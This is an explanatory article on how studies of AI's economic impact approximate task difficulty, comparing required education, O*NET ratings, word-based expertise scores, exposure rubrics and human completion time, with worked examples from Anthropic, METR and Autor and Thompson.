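# Proxies for task difficulty in studies of AI's economic impact

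## What is task difficulty, and why do studies need a proxy for it?

Task difficulty is how much time, skill or knowledge a task demands of whoever does it. Economists and AI researchers want to know whether AI helps more with hard work or with easy work, because a technology that takes over simple chores changes a job differently from one that takes over the parts people spent years learning. But researchers cannot measure difficulty directly, and the main public database of American jobs does not record it. Studies therefore use a proxy, an observable quantity that researchers hope rises and falls with difficulty, such as years of schooling or the number of minutes a skilled person needs to do the task.

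### Tasks, occupations and the missing column

Economists usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result. A barber's tasks, for example, include cutting hair, sterilising instruments and keeping records. A task instance is one concrete case of a task. Writing fiction or nonfiction prose is a task, and writing the third chapter of a particular novel is an instance of it (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating time spent on work tasks*). Strictly speaking, difficulty is a property of instances. Writing a two-line catalogue blurb is also an instance of writing prose, so any single difficulty score for that task has to average over the blurb and the novel.

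Researchers also need a rule for where one task ends and the next begins. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit AI evaluator METR counts work as one task only if it is a coherent unit that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one. But many hours of debugging a complex system count as one long task, because each repair brings up new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

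Most of the American research takes its list of tasks from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The current release holds 18,838 task statements in the file *Task Statements*, and each statement belongs to exactly one occupation. A companion file, *Task Ratings*, scores tasks on their importance to the occupation, their relevance and their frequency, but not on their difficulty. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilising instruments as highly important, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, but that rating doesn't show which of the two takes more skill. O\*NET also doesn't record how long one instance of a task takes. Other files cover education, training, skills and abilities, but they describe whole occupations, so a lawyer's years of study apply equally to arguing an appeal and filling in a routine form.

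### Exposure, speedup and success rate

Studies of AI and work report several outcomes that are easy to run together with difficulty.

Exposure is a score for how far AI could do or speed up a task or an occupation, whether or not anyone uses it there. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, count a task as exposed if access to a current AI system could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. Drafting a standard tenancy agreement would be exposed on this definition if AI could cut the work from an hour to thirty minutes, even in an office where nobody uses AI.

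Speedup is human completion time (how long a competent person needs without AI) divided by the time the task takes with AI. A report that takes 60 minutes without AI and 20 minutes with it has a speedup of 3. The exposure threshold just described is a possible speedup of 2. The time with AI has to include everything the person still does. In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) lists prompting, waiting for the output, checking it, and writing code by hand as parts of this time.

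Success rate is the share of attempts in which the AI's output meets a stated standard. If an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) tries six times to fix a bug and three of the fixes pass the tests, its success rate on that bug is 50%.

A high success rate does not guarantee a large speedup. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes by hand, that prompting the AI and checking its answer takes c minutes, that the AI succeeds with probability p, and that after a failure the person does the whole task alone. The expected time with AI is then c + (1 − p)T, which gives

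speedup = T / (c + (1 − p)T).

If a 60-minute task needs 15 minutes of prompting and checking, an AI that succeeds half the time gives a speedup of 60/45, or about 1.3. If another 60-minute task needs 50 minutes of prompting and checking, the speedup is only 1.2 even if the AI never fails. The second task is easier for the AI, but using the AI saves less time on it. In this simple model, AI saves time only when its success rate, p, is greater than c/T, the time spent prompting and checking divided by the time the task takes without AI. That time therefore matters as much as the AI's ability. Real users can save more time than the model predicts, for instance by repairing a half-right answer instead of starting again, or do worse if they miss an error.

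### Hard for people and hard for AI

A task's difficulty for a person can differ greatly from its difficulty for a machine. In long multiplication, as taught in schools, a person multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so multiplying an n-digit number by an m-digit number takes n × m small products, plus the additions. Two two-digit numbers need 4 products, and two eight-digit numbers need 64, which is sixteen times as many. A calculator returns either answer at once, with almost no extra work for the longer numbers.

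A simple calculator with a ten-digit display fails when the result has more than ten digits, however much or little work the problem would take by hand. It can multiply 99,999 by 99,999, which takes 25 single-digit multiplications by hand, because the result, 9,999,800,001, has ten digits. But it cannot display the result of 9,999,999,999 × 9, which has eleven digits, even though that problem takes only ten single-digit multiplications by hand. Ranking the two problems by human effort would therefore put them in the wrong order of difficulty for the calculator.

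Today's AI systems are far more general than calculators, but mismatches of this kind remain. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that operate a computer, includes tasks in which a pop-up window moves around the screen. A person can close it without thinking, but an agent that sees the screen only through occasional screenshots cannot do so reliably, because the window may have moved by the time the agent clicks.

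The claim that a task is hard is incomplete unless it specifies for whom. Across most work, tasks that are harder for people may also be harder for AI, and much research depends on this. But a researcher who defines difficulty by human effort and then treats the scores as predictions about AI has assumed this relationship, which needs to be tested with evidence.

### Four proxies

Four kinds of proxy are in common use, and all of them start from people:

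- Required education observes the schooling that workers in an occupation have, or the schooling that someone judges a task to need.
- Database scores observe what workers and job analysts report about an occupation's skills, abilities and tasks, which researchers then combine into a number.
- Human completion time observes how long competent people take over a task instance when they work without AI.
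- Expert ratings observe a specialist's opinion of how hard an instance is, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 10. Some studies ask an AI model in the specialist's place.

Even for people, a task's difficulty can depend on whether it is measured by time or by schooling. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, gave the METR researcher David Rein an example in episode *47* (2026). Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving a separable differential equation, a standard exercise in a calculus course, takes about as long for someone who knows the method. The two tasks are equally difficult if measured by time, but the equation requires years more schooling, and most people would say it is harder.

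Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out. Many tests already ask questions that fewer and fewer people can answer, and AI models had come to do well on them, even on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, while still struggling with everyday errands that were only slightly complicated. The time a task takes people who already have the expertise may come closer to measuring something like the number of actions it requires, though Rein called that idea "problematic and mushy" and hard to put into practice. An economist might reasonably want to include expertise. One who studies how AI affects the value of training has to include it, because it is what the employer pays for. So choosing a proxy partly means choosing which kind of difficulty to study, and better data would not remove that choice.

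### What a good proxy has to do

In May 2026 Fulcrum, a group that works on evaluating AI, set out four requirements in the post *tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*. Fulcrum would ideally give every task an Elo rating, the kind of number calculated for chess players from who beat whom. A task would count as the winner whenever a model failed at it. If every task had a rating, including those no AI has yet solved, one could forecast progress simply by plotting the models' ratings over time and seeing when the line passes the hardest task. But the ratings are calculated from results, and the results for unsolved tasks can't distinguish a task slightly out of reach from one far out of reach. Studies therefore need a proxy for the missing rating.

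A proxy for task difficulty must be measurable before AI can do the task. The AI's own success rate does not meet this requirement, but human completion time does, at least for shorter tasks, because a person can be timed on a problem that no model can solve.

A proxy should also be interpretable, meaning that people can judge roughly where an unfamiliar task falls on it. Most professionals can guess whether a task in their field would take an hour or a week. Hardly anyone could estimate eight separate scores for a task as easily, even if those scores together predict better.

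The stability requirement is that the difficulty of the hardest tasks models can do, as measured by the proxy, rises at a fairly regular pace from year to year, so that a forecaster can extrapolate the trend. This matters less to an economist who wants to describe how people use AI this month.

Sufficiency is the most demanding of the four. Fulcrum's post writes it as

true difficulty = f(proxy) + ε,

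where f is some function and ε is whatever is left over. Taken by itself the equation says little, since one can always call the remainder ε. The force of the requirement is that ε should be small, and that no other feature of the task should predict it. Put simply, tasks with equal scores should be equally hard, apart from chance.

Human completion time may miss differences in how hard tasks are for a model. Suppose two programming tasks each take a skilled person two hours. One is to write a script that converts a file of customer records from one format to another, with tests that the script either passes or fails. The other is to make a website's sign-up page less confusing for new customers. Measured by human completion time, the two are equally difficult. For the conversion script, a model can run the tests, see what broke and try again. For the sign-up page, it has to work out what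 "less confusing" means to this company, and it has no quick way to tell whether it has succeeded. *Benchmarking Real Work*, the companion post to Fulcrum's, calls tasks like the second "fuzzy", meaning that the goal is unclear or that it is hard to check whether anyone has reached it. If models do worse on fuzzy tasks than on clean ones of the same length, human completion time is not a sufficient proxy for difficulty.

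The failure would also distort a test's overall results, because clean tasks are easier to grade and so more likely to be included. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds on 80% of clean two-hour tasks and 40% of fuzzy ones. Its success rate would be 76% on a test with nine clean tasks for every fuzzy one, but 60% in an office where the two are equally common. The test would overstate how well the model handles two-hour work in that office, even if every task's duration were correct. One remedy is to record several features of each task and see which of them predict whether the model fails. Fulcrum's post favours this approach and considers the combined cost of human and AI labour the most useful feature to track.

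### What economists and safety evaluators want from the measure

These requirements come from people who forecast AI capabilities, and economists would probably rank them differently. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) explains that economists built exposure measures to estimate how much time a new technology would save workers, and then to reason about its effects on the labour market. For that they need a proxy that covers the whole economy, including nurses and roofers as well as programmers. Required education and database scores cover that range, but timed attempts are too narrow. METR's original suite had only about 170 tasks, and its larger current suite still consists mainly of work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Economists would also like an early signal. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, uses records of real conversations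 to estimate the complexity of tasks, the skills involved and Claude's success, and presents these measures as a leading indicator of economic impact.

Safety evaluators can study a much narrower range of work than economists, as long as it is relevant to the risks they are assessing. In the AXRP interview, Rein said METR is most concerned that AI systems could come to do most of the research that improves AI, making progress accelerate faster than developers can test or supervise the results. Evaluators therefore want to know how close current systems are to that point and how fast they are approaching it. To measure this, METR converts completion times into a time horizon, the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. The tasks have to cover software engineering, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and extend well beyond what current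 models can do. The METR note treats the slope of the long-run trend as more important than the exact figure for any one system, whereas an economist estimating how many hours AI saves a paralegal this year needs that figure to be accurate.

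## What does required education measure?

Required education is the easiest of the four proxies to obtain for a whole economy, and people understand its unit without explanation. But researchers use the phrase for at least four different quantities, and the same piece of work can score quite differently on each.

| Measure | What it describes | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Entry education | An occupation | Government analysts judge what a new worker typically needs |
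| Worker attainment | An occupation | Surveys ask people in the job how much schooling they have |
| Prompt schooling | A conversation with an AI model | A model estimates the years of education needed to understand what the user wrote |
| Predicted task schooling | A task description | A statistical model predicts years of education from the wording |

Entry education and worker attainment are both government statistics about whole occupations. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lists the education typically needed to enter each occupation, such as a high-school diploma or a bachelor's degree. O\*NET sorts occupations more roughly, into five Job Zones based on how much preparation they need. Job Zones also count experience and on-the-job training, so an occupation that people enter through a long apprenticeship can be in a higher zone than its educational requirement alone would suggest.

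Worker attainment often exceeds entry education because many people have more schooling than their job requires. It also changes with the labour market. If a recession pushes graduates into bar work, the average bartender's schooling rises even though the work is no harder.

Neither statistic can distinguish between two tasks in the same occupation. Prompt schooling and predicted task schooling, both from Anthropic's January 2026 report on how people use Claude, are meant to do so. The two measures are much less similar than their shared unit suggests.

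### The schooling needed to read a prompt

To measure prompt schooling, Anthropic took a million conversations from a single week in November 2025 on Claude.ai, its consumer site, and another million transcripts from its API, the interface through which businesses connect their own software to Claude. A Claude model then estimated how many years of education a person would need to understand the user's prompt in each conversation, and how many to understand the reply. The researchers also matched conversations to O\*NET tasks and averaged the estimates for each task. When they studied how these averages relate to other quantities, they kept only tasks with at least 100 conversations. Requests for help with software development averaged 13.8 years, and those about managing everyday life averaged 9.1.

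In one of two checks on these estimates, Anthropic compared them with a human researcher's ratings of a small set of Claude.ai transcripts. It could use only transcripts on which users had sent feedback, because those users had given permission for someone to read them. For the API, it used internal and synthetic data. Anthropic acknowledges that neither set fully represents real traffic, but the comparison led it to revise or drop some of the questions it had planned to ask the model.

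For the second check, the researchers averaged prompt schooling over the tasks in each occupation and plotted it against the share of workers aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, which BLS had tabulated from the 2022 and 2023 American Community Surveys. The two rise together, which is reassuring, but this is a fairly easy test to pass. The plot shows only the averages of twenty equal groups, which makes the trend clear but hides how far individual occupations stray from it. The check also doesn't show whether harder tasks within an occupation get higher scores, and distinguishing those tasks is the main reason to want a task-level measure.

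Anthropic is very confident that the measure is "directionally accurate", meaning that tasks with higher averages are likely to be more complex. But it warns readers not to treat any of its estimates as exact, and says that Claude may somewhat underestimate the years of education that many tasks need.

Anthropic has been less careful about what the number measures. Its January report defines it as the schooling needed to understand the prompt, but also uses it as the core measure of a task's complexity. *Data Documentation*, from the same release, describes it as education "required for the task". A summary post goes further and concludes from it that AI's productivity gains are going to tasks that need "relatively high human capital". Anthropic's June 2026 report calls it a reading level, which is the most accurate of these descriptions.

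A prompt's reading level can be a poor guide to the skill a task requires. A ten-year-old could read "the login page is broken again, please fix it", so that prompt gets a low score even if the repair would take a professional programmer two days. A prompt containing a page from a medical journal and a request to change British spelling to American gets a high score, although the job needs almost no medical knowledge.

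The June figures suggest that such mismatches are common and follow a pattern. Anthropic found that Claude's replies scored about one year of education higher than the prompts, and noted that prompts are often terse and informal. The gap was widest when people described something they wanted built: 2.6 years for images and graphics, 1.9 for games and 1.7 for apps and websites. It was close to zero for blog posts, academic papers and emails, possibly because people often paste in a draft or source material in the style they want. So the score depends partly on how much of the work's own language the user includes, which is usually some thesis prose in a request to improve a chapter but may be no code at all in a request for a game.

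Terse prompts lower a task's average prompt schooling, and averaging over many conversations doesn't correct for this because they seem to be more common when people want something built. Prompt schooling therefore probably understates the difficulty of programming relative to academic writing. If terse prompts were equally common for every task, they would lower all the averages by a similar amount and leave the ranking mostly intact.

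The score also depends on who writes the prompt. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic found that the education level of prompts rises by almost one year for each year since the user signed up. Longer-standing users may bring harder work or just write more elaborate prompts, and the measure can't separate the two. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average on Claude.ai fell from 12.2 years to 11.9, while the share of personal conversations grew and more people asked simple questions about topics such as sports results and the weather. A shift in how people use Claude can lower the average without any particular task becoming easier.

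### Predicting schooling from a task description

Prompt schooling exists only for tasks that people bring to Claude. To compare those tasks with the rest of the economy, Anthropic needed a score for every task in O\*NET, which has no education figures for individual tasks. So it predicted them:

1. A pretrained language model converts each task statement into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places statements with similar meanings close together.
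2. Each task starts with the BLS education level of its occupation. All of a legal secretary's tasks, for instance, start at 12 years, a high-school education.
3. A ridge regression learns to predict that starting level from the embedding.
4. The regression's prediction then becomes the task's score.

If yᵢ is the starting level for task i and xᵢ is its embedding, ridge regression chooses a constant a and a set of weights b that minimise

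Σ (yᵢ − a − b·xᵢ)² + λ‖b‖².

The first part is the squared error of the predictions. The second part penalises large weights so that a model with so many inputs doesn't memorise the data, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The score for task i is a + b·xᵢ.

Anthropic's model applies the same weights to every occupation, so a task's predicted education level can be far above or below its occupation's. For example, legal secretaries search publications and databases for laws and court decisions that bear on a pending case. The model predicts 17.7 years of education for this task, well beyond a four-year degree, because the description resembles tasks that lawyers and paralegals typically do.

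The regression is fitted to predict the occupation's education level, so 17.7 is an error of 5.7 years. A perfect fit would give every task its occupation's level, which would make the scores useless for comparing tasks within a job. The method therefore works only if its errors are informative. Some of them probably are, since searching case law does look like one of the more demanding things a legal secretary does. But O\*NET has no task-level education figures to check the errors against, so it is hard to tell which ones are informative. And 17.7 years can't literally be a requirement if people with a high-school education do these searches for a living. The score is better read as a sign that the task resembles the work of people with that much schooling.

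### Removing the tasks that Claude covers

Anthropic used these scores to test whether people use Claude for work that requires more education than average. The average O\*NET task, weighted by employment, requires a predicted 13.2 years of schooling. Tasks that appear in the Claude.ai data ("covered" tasks) average 14.4 years, about the level of a two-year college degree. The 13.2 average includes covered tasks, so the gap between covered and uncovered tasks is larger than 1.2 years. For example, if covered tasks made up a hypothetical 30% of the total, the rest would average 12.7 years.

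This finding describes which tasks people bring to a chatbot. A task counts as covered if it appears in at least 15 out of a million conversations, however well Claude handled it. The finding therefore doesn't show whether AI is faster or more successful on tasks that need more schooling.

Anthropic then deleted the covered tasks from each occupation and recalculated the average years of required education for the remaining tasks. The average fell in most occupations, which the report calls deskilling. Technical writers lose "Analyze developments in specific field to determine need for revisions" (18.7 years) and reviewing published materials (16.4), but keep tasks such as drawing sketches (13.6) and observing production activities (13.5). If these four tasks were the whole job, its average would fall by two years, from about 15.6 to 13.6. Travel agents lose planning itineraries and calculating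 trip costs (both around 13.5), and keep printing tickets (12.0) and collecting payments (11.5).

In some occupations, the average required education rises instead. Real estate managers, for example, no longer maintain sales records (12.8 years of education) or compare rents with market rates (12.6 years), but they still have to secure loans, negotiate with architecture firms and meet with boards.

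The exercise makes the strong assumption that people stop doing a task once it shows up in Claude's conversations. Anthropic notes that when a conversation matches a teacher's task of giving a lecture, it isn't clear that the teacher spends any less time lecturing. It also notes that the most complex tasks people bring to Claude tend to be the ones where Claude performs worst. Experienced professionals might then become more valuable, because someone has to judge the quality of the output.

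Required education may also be a poor measure of difficulty in teaching. Several teaching jobs count as deskilled because Claude covers grading, advising students, research and writing grant applications, which leaves the teacher with lecturing in person and managing a classroom. Many teachers would say that managing a classroom is the hardest part of the job. It gets a lower education score because its description has less in common with the work of highly educated people.

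### Expertise without diplomas

Removing tasks from a job to see what is left is an idea from two economists at MIT. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, define expertise as a worker's capability to perform specific tasks, whether or not it came from school. In their model, each worker in an occupation must be able to do all of the tasks that machines haven't taken over. Expert tasks raise the wage, and they also keep out people who can't do them. If automation removes a job's expert tasks, more people qualify for it, so its wages fall and its employment rises. If it removes the simple tasks, the job becomes more specialised, so wages rise and employment falls. (All of these changes are relative to the rest of the economy.)

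Autor and Thompson's main example is a pair of clerical jobs that both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving work. Inventory clerks lost tasks like computing prices and kept counting, weighing and stocking goods. Autor and Thompson report that between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly wage, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43. A score that only counted the routine tasks in each job would not have shown this difference.

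To test the model on 303 occupations, the two economists gave every task an expertise score. The score doesn't use schooling or even the meaning of the task descriptions. It assumes that people who often discuss the same specialised things develop short words for them. A description full of words that are rare overall and occur mostly in one field therefore probably describes specialised work. For example, "elasticity" is uncommon and usually relates to economics. "Pernicious" is also uncommon, but it appears in writing on many subjects, so it is weaker evidence of expertise.

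The calculation starts from the Standard Frequency Index, which scores words by how often they appear in a large sample of American school and college reading:

SFI = 10 × (log₁₀U + 4).

Here U is the word's frequency per million words, reduced if the word appears in only a few subject areas. "Color" has an SFI of 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" about a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtract the index from 100, so that specialised words score high. They average the word scores in each task, then the task scores in each occupation, and rescale the results so that the average in 1980 is zero and one unit, written σ, is one standard deviation across occupations. Some words, like "mop", are rare in textbooks but hardly technical. To correct for this, they use a list of 3,000 words that most fourth-graders know, and lower the scores of familiar words that seem too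 high and raise the scores of unfamiliar words that seem too low.

The expertise score, a measure of skill, predicts wages well. In 2018, occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 36% more. Among occupations whose workers had similar levels of education, the difference was still about 18%, so the score reflects more than schooling.

The more demanding test is whether changes in expertise predict changes in pay. Autor and Thompson compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and calculated how gaining or losing tasks had changed the expertise each job required. A rise in expertise of one standard deviation predicted a wage increase of about 18%. With the number of tasks held constant, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations predicted a 5% fall in employment, as the model implies.

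These are averages, and individual occupations vary a great deal. Changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the variation in wage growth that remains after accounting for the other factors in the analysis. The employment result also comes mainly from the tasks that jobs lost, and the estimate for newly added tasks is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. Autor and Thompson also concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for another reason. Computers had made clerks more productive, so employers may have needed fewer of them.

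### The electrician's wires

Schooling and expertise can give nearly opposite rankings of occupations. In Autor and Thompson's data for 1980, construction workers and mechanics averaged 0.69σ on expertise, although only about 4% had a college degree. Professionals averaged 0.09σ, and 62% had a college degree. Electricians' average score for 1980 and 2018 is 0.91σ, higher than roughly three quarters of the workforce, while proofreaders' is −0.41σ. Across the whole workforce, the two measures are positively but weakly correlated. In 1980, workers who hadn't finished high school were in occupations averaging −0.22σ, and those with a postgraduate degree were in occupations averaging 0.28σ.

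Anthropic's example of the conflict, from its own scores, is the electrician's task "Connect wires to circuit breakers, transformers, or other components", which would rank high on expertise but has low predicted schooling. The word-based expertise score is high because terms like "circuit breaker" and "transformer" are uncommon outside electrical work. Predicted schooling is low because the description resembles those of other tasks that involve installing and repairing equipment, and people enter most occupations that do this work with a high-school diploma. Electricians train for years, but mostly through apprenticeships, which don't count as years of school.

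Measuring expertise instead of schooling can reverse a deskilling result. Suppose an electrician's job consisted of writing reports and wiring. In this invented example, reports need 13.5 years of schooling and score −0.5σ on expertise, because their description uses everyday words, while wiring needs 12 years and scores 1σ. If AI takes over the reports, the job's average schooling falls from 12.75 years to 12, which looks like deskilling, but its average expertise rises from 0.25σ to 1σ. Someone who treated schooling as expertise would expect electricians' wages to fall and their numbers to grow, whereas Autor and Thompson's framework predicts higher wages and fewer electricians, relative to other occupations.

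Anthropic suggests that, if years of schooling can stand in for expertise, wages might fall and employment rise for technical writers and travel agents, while the reverse might happen to real estate managers. That assumption looks doubtful for technical writers. One of their tasks, analysing developments in a field to see what needs revising, is rated at 18.7 years of schooling, but its description contains hardly any specialised words, so it might well score low on expertise. Anthropic did not repeat the analysis with expertise scores, which makes it hard to know how many of the occupations it classed as deskilled would still be classed that way.

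The expertise score isn't always right when the two measures disagree. Autor and Thompson admit that it underrates specialised work described in ordinary words, as often happens in science and engineering. Executives score low for a similar reason, because their official descriptions are full of phrases like "prepare plans" and "improve efficiency". Among managers, occupations with higher expertise scores tend to pay less. The score could also be underrating the technical writer's task because of how it is worded. Both measures depend on how someone at the Department of Labor chose to describe the work.

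### When schooling is a reasonable proxy

Schooling has several advantages for comparisons between occupations. Government surveys provide regularly updated figures for every occupation, and these figures are closely tied to pay. In Autor and Thompson's analysis, the share of an occupation's workers with a college degree by itself accounts for about 65% of the differences in wages between occupations in 2018, compared with 49% for expertise alone and 76% for the two together. Schooling is therefore the better choice for an economist who can use only one of them to study whether AI reaches well-paid or badly paid work.

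A link with wages doesn't quite establish a link with difficulty, because some of what a degree earns comes from the credential itself. If a state began to require a bachelor's degree for a licence that had previously needed only a diploma, the occupation's entry education would rise by four years and its wages would probably rise as fewer people qualified, but the work would be the same. Worker attainment has a similar weakness over longer periods. The share of workers with a college degree grew in all twelve of the broad occupational groups that Autor and Thompson followed from 1980 to 2018, including cleaning and protective services, where the expertise of the work fell slightly. Measuring difficulty by attainment would therefore suggest that these jobs were getting harder.

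Variation within a job is a problem mainly for entry education and worker attainment. Predicted task schooling at least scores the legal secretary's database search separately from the rest of the job. Such a rough score may be enough to divide tasks into a half that needs more schooling and a half that needs less, but it is a much less convincing basis for claiming that a particular job will lose two years' worth of skill.

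The most serious objection to using required education in studies of AI is that it barely reflects manual skill. O\*NET rates abilities such as finger dexterity separately. This omission might matter little if AI took over desk work and manual work at the same rate, but the Claude data consist almost entirely of work that people can do through text. Removing the covered tasks therefore leaves a disproportionate amount of hands-on work, for which schooling is most likely to understate skill. This biases the results towards finding more deskilling than there is.

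## What can occupational task databases say about difficulty?

Schooling barely reflects manual skill, and most measures of schooling describe whole occupations. By contrast, O\*NET has ratings of individual tasks and of the physical and mental abilities each occupation requires. Researchers have turned such ratings and descriptions into scores for more than twenty years, first to study computers and then to study AI. Most of these scores estimate what a machine could take over rather than how hard the work is.

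### What the ratings record

O\*NET replaced an older government reference work, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, as the sociologist Michael Handel explains in a paper on the database. Its ratings come from different people depending on what they describe:

| Rating | Describes | Who supplies it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A task | Workers and occupational experts | Share who say it is part of the job |
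| Importance | A task | Workers and occupational experts | Five-point scale |
| Frequency | A task | Workers and occupational experts | Seven categories, from yearly or less to hourly or more |
| Abilities | An occupation | Eight trained analysts | Importance and level of 52 abilities |
| Skills | An occupation | Eight trained analysts | Importance and level of 35 skills |

O\*NET classifies a task as core if at least 67% of respondents consider it relevant and its average importance rating is at least 3. The rest are supplemental. The latest O\*NET release has task ratings for 911 occupations.

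Neither the importance nor the rarity of a task is a good guide to its difficulty. The barbers' ratings showed this for importance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that the survey doesn't define "importance", so workers may interpret it differently. They calculate from O\*NET data that oral surgeons give anaesthesia almost five times a day and treat snoring with a laser about once every twelve days, but the laser treatment may be rare only because few patients ask for it.

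O\*NET's level ratings come closest to measuring difficulty, because analysts judge how much of each ability the work demands. But they rate only whole occupations, not individual tasks. There is also no obvious way to combine the ratings into a single difficulty score. Of the 52 abilities, 31 are physical, psychomotor or sensory and 21 are cognitive, and the database doesn't provide weights for comparing, say, finger dexterity with deductive reasoning.

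Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans used the ability ratings for another purpose, to estimate each occupation's exposure to AI. They linked AI's progress on benchmarks to the abilities each occupation needs, according to *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026).

### From routine work to machine learning

This research follows a distinction that David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane drew in 2003 between routine and non-routine tasks. They called a task routine if it followed explicit rules that someone could program into a computer, and non-routine if it needed judgement or adaptation that nobody knew how to write down. Economists combine this with a distinction between cognitive and manual work, so bookkeeping is routine cognitive work and driving a lorry through a city is non-routine manual work.

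The routine split is a theory of what was hard for late twentieth-century computers. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand is slow and error-prone for a person, but it is about as routine as work can be. The theory held up well. Autor, Levy and Murnane found that American work moved away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998, mostly within occupations whose titles stayed the same. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes how computers took over routine clerical and factory work and made programmers, designers and analysts more productive.

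By 2018, machine-learning systems could infer the rules for a task from examples, so people no longer had to write them down. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock therefore drew up a rubric for judging how suitable work is for machine learning, and collected crowd-sourced ratings of the activities in O\*NET. They found that tasks in the same occupation often differ sharply in suitability, which is a good reason not to score occupations as single units. To score an occupation, they weighted each task by its importance.

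Rankings of jobs by exposure to AI changed within a few years. Evaluations of exposure to machine learning did not show that better-paid occupations were more exposed, but the first large study of language models did. The work had hardly changed in that time, but the technology had, so exposure can't be a measure of how hard the work is for people.

### The rubric for language models

That study was Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, from OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. It is the source of the exposure threshold that many later papers use. Each task gets one of three labels:

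- E0, no exposure: the language model saves little or no time at equal quality, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone could cut the time the task takes by at least half.
- E2, exposure with added software: a chatbot alone couldn't do this, but software built on top of the model could.

Equal quality means that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. The rubric had a separate label, E3, for tasks that needed image capabilities, but the researchers merged it into E2 for the analysis. They admit the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but chose it because annotators could apply it easily. They set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. In their own trial labelling, it roughly matched whether the software could do the core of the task.

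People mostly labelled the 2,087 *detailed work activities*, short descriptions that several occupations can share, rather than the 19,265 tasks. The researchers labelled the clearly physical activities, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the other activities and some of the tasks. The contractors knew language models well, but they did not come from a wide range of occupations and mostly couldn't see which occupation an activity belonged to. The occupation matters for an activity like "Execute sales or other financial transactions", which a casino cashier does in person and an online merchant does on a computer. An early version of GPT-4 then labelled every task paired with its occupation, using a prompt that the researchers had adjusted to bring the model's labels closer to the human ones.

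They combined the labels into three scores, which they wrote as α, β and ζ:

α = E1, β = E1 + 0.5 × E2, ζ = E1 + E2.

Here E1 and E2 are the shares of an occupation's tasks with each label, and a core task counts twice as much as a supplemental one. The half weight in β allows for the investment that extra software would need. Suppose an occupation has three core tasks, labelled E1, E2 and E0, and two supplemental tasks, labelled E1 and E0. The weights are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, totaling 8. Then α is 3/8, β is 4/8 and ζ is 5/8.

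| Score | Human and GPT-4 labels agree | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| α | 80.8% | 0.22 |
| β | 65.6% | 0.59 |
| ζ | 82.1% | 0.65 |

The 80.8% agreement on α is not far above chance. People marked 15% of tasks as E1 and GPT-4 marked 14%, so two raters who assigned the label at random at those rates would still agree about 75% of the time. The published figures imply that GPT-4 gave E1 to only about a third of the tasks that people marked E1. For ζ, random labelling would produce agreement of about 50%, so 82.1% is well above chance. The raters broadly agreed on whether AI could help with a task at all, but mostly disagreed on whether a chatbot would be enough.

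The labels also depended on the rubric's wording. When GPT-4 labelled the tasks under two versions of the rubric, its two sets of ζ labels agreed 82.4% of the time, hardly more often than GPT-4 agreed with people. Averaging over an occupation's tasks cancels some of this noise, and Eloundou and colleagues report close agreement at the occupation level.

Using β, *GPTs are GPTs* estimated that 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. The later version, published in *Science* in 2024, shows how much the estimates depend on added software. Language models with simple interfaces affected more than half the tasks in about 1.8% of jobs. That share rose to just over 46% when the estimate included current and likely future software.

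These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the human annotators had models of the GPT-3.5 generation in mind. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, addressed this problem by rating the same work at four dated stages: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models and AI agents. Language models from three companies estimated how much time AI could save at each stage, whether it could finish the work alone, and where people would keep an advantage.

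Language models have largely replaced human annotators, which makes annotation easy to repeat, but the results still differ. Steele and Cruz compared six sets of projections for occupations, including those of Brynjolfsson's and Eloundou's groups, and found marked differences between them. They averaged several sets, which is reasonable for career advice but gives a number that is hard to interpret.

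### Exposed work can be easy or hard

An annotator applying the 2023 rubric only has to judge whether AI would halve the time a task takes, regardless of how long that is or how much knowledge and skill the task requires. An easy task such as sorting recycling by hand can therefore be largely unexposed, because a language model can't do physical work, while a hard task such as drafting a legal brief is exposed. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) give both examples in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* and connect them to Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning is comparatively easy for machines, while the perception and movement that people manage without effort are hard for them.

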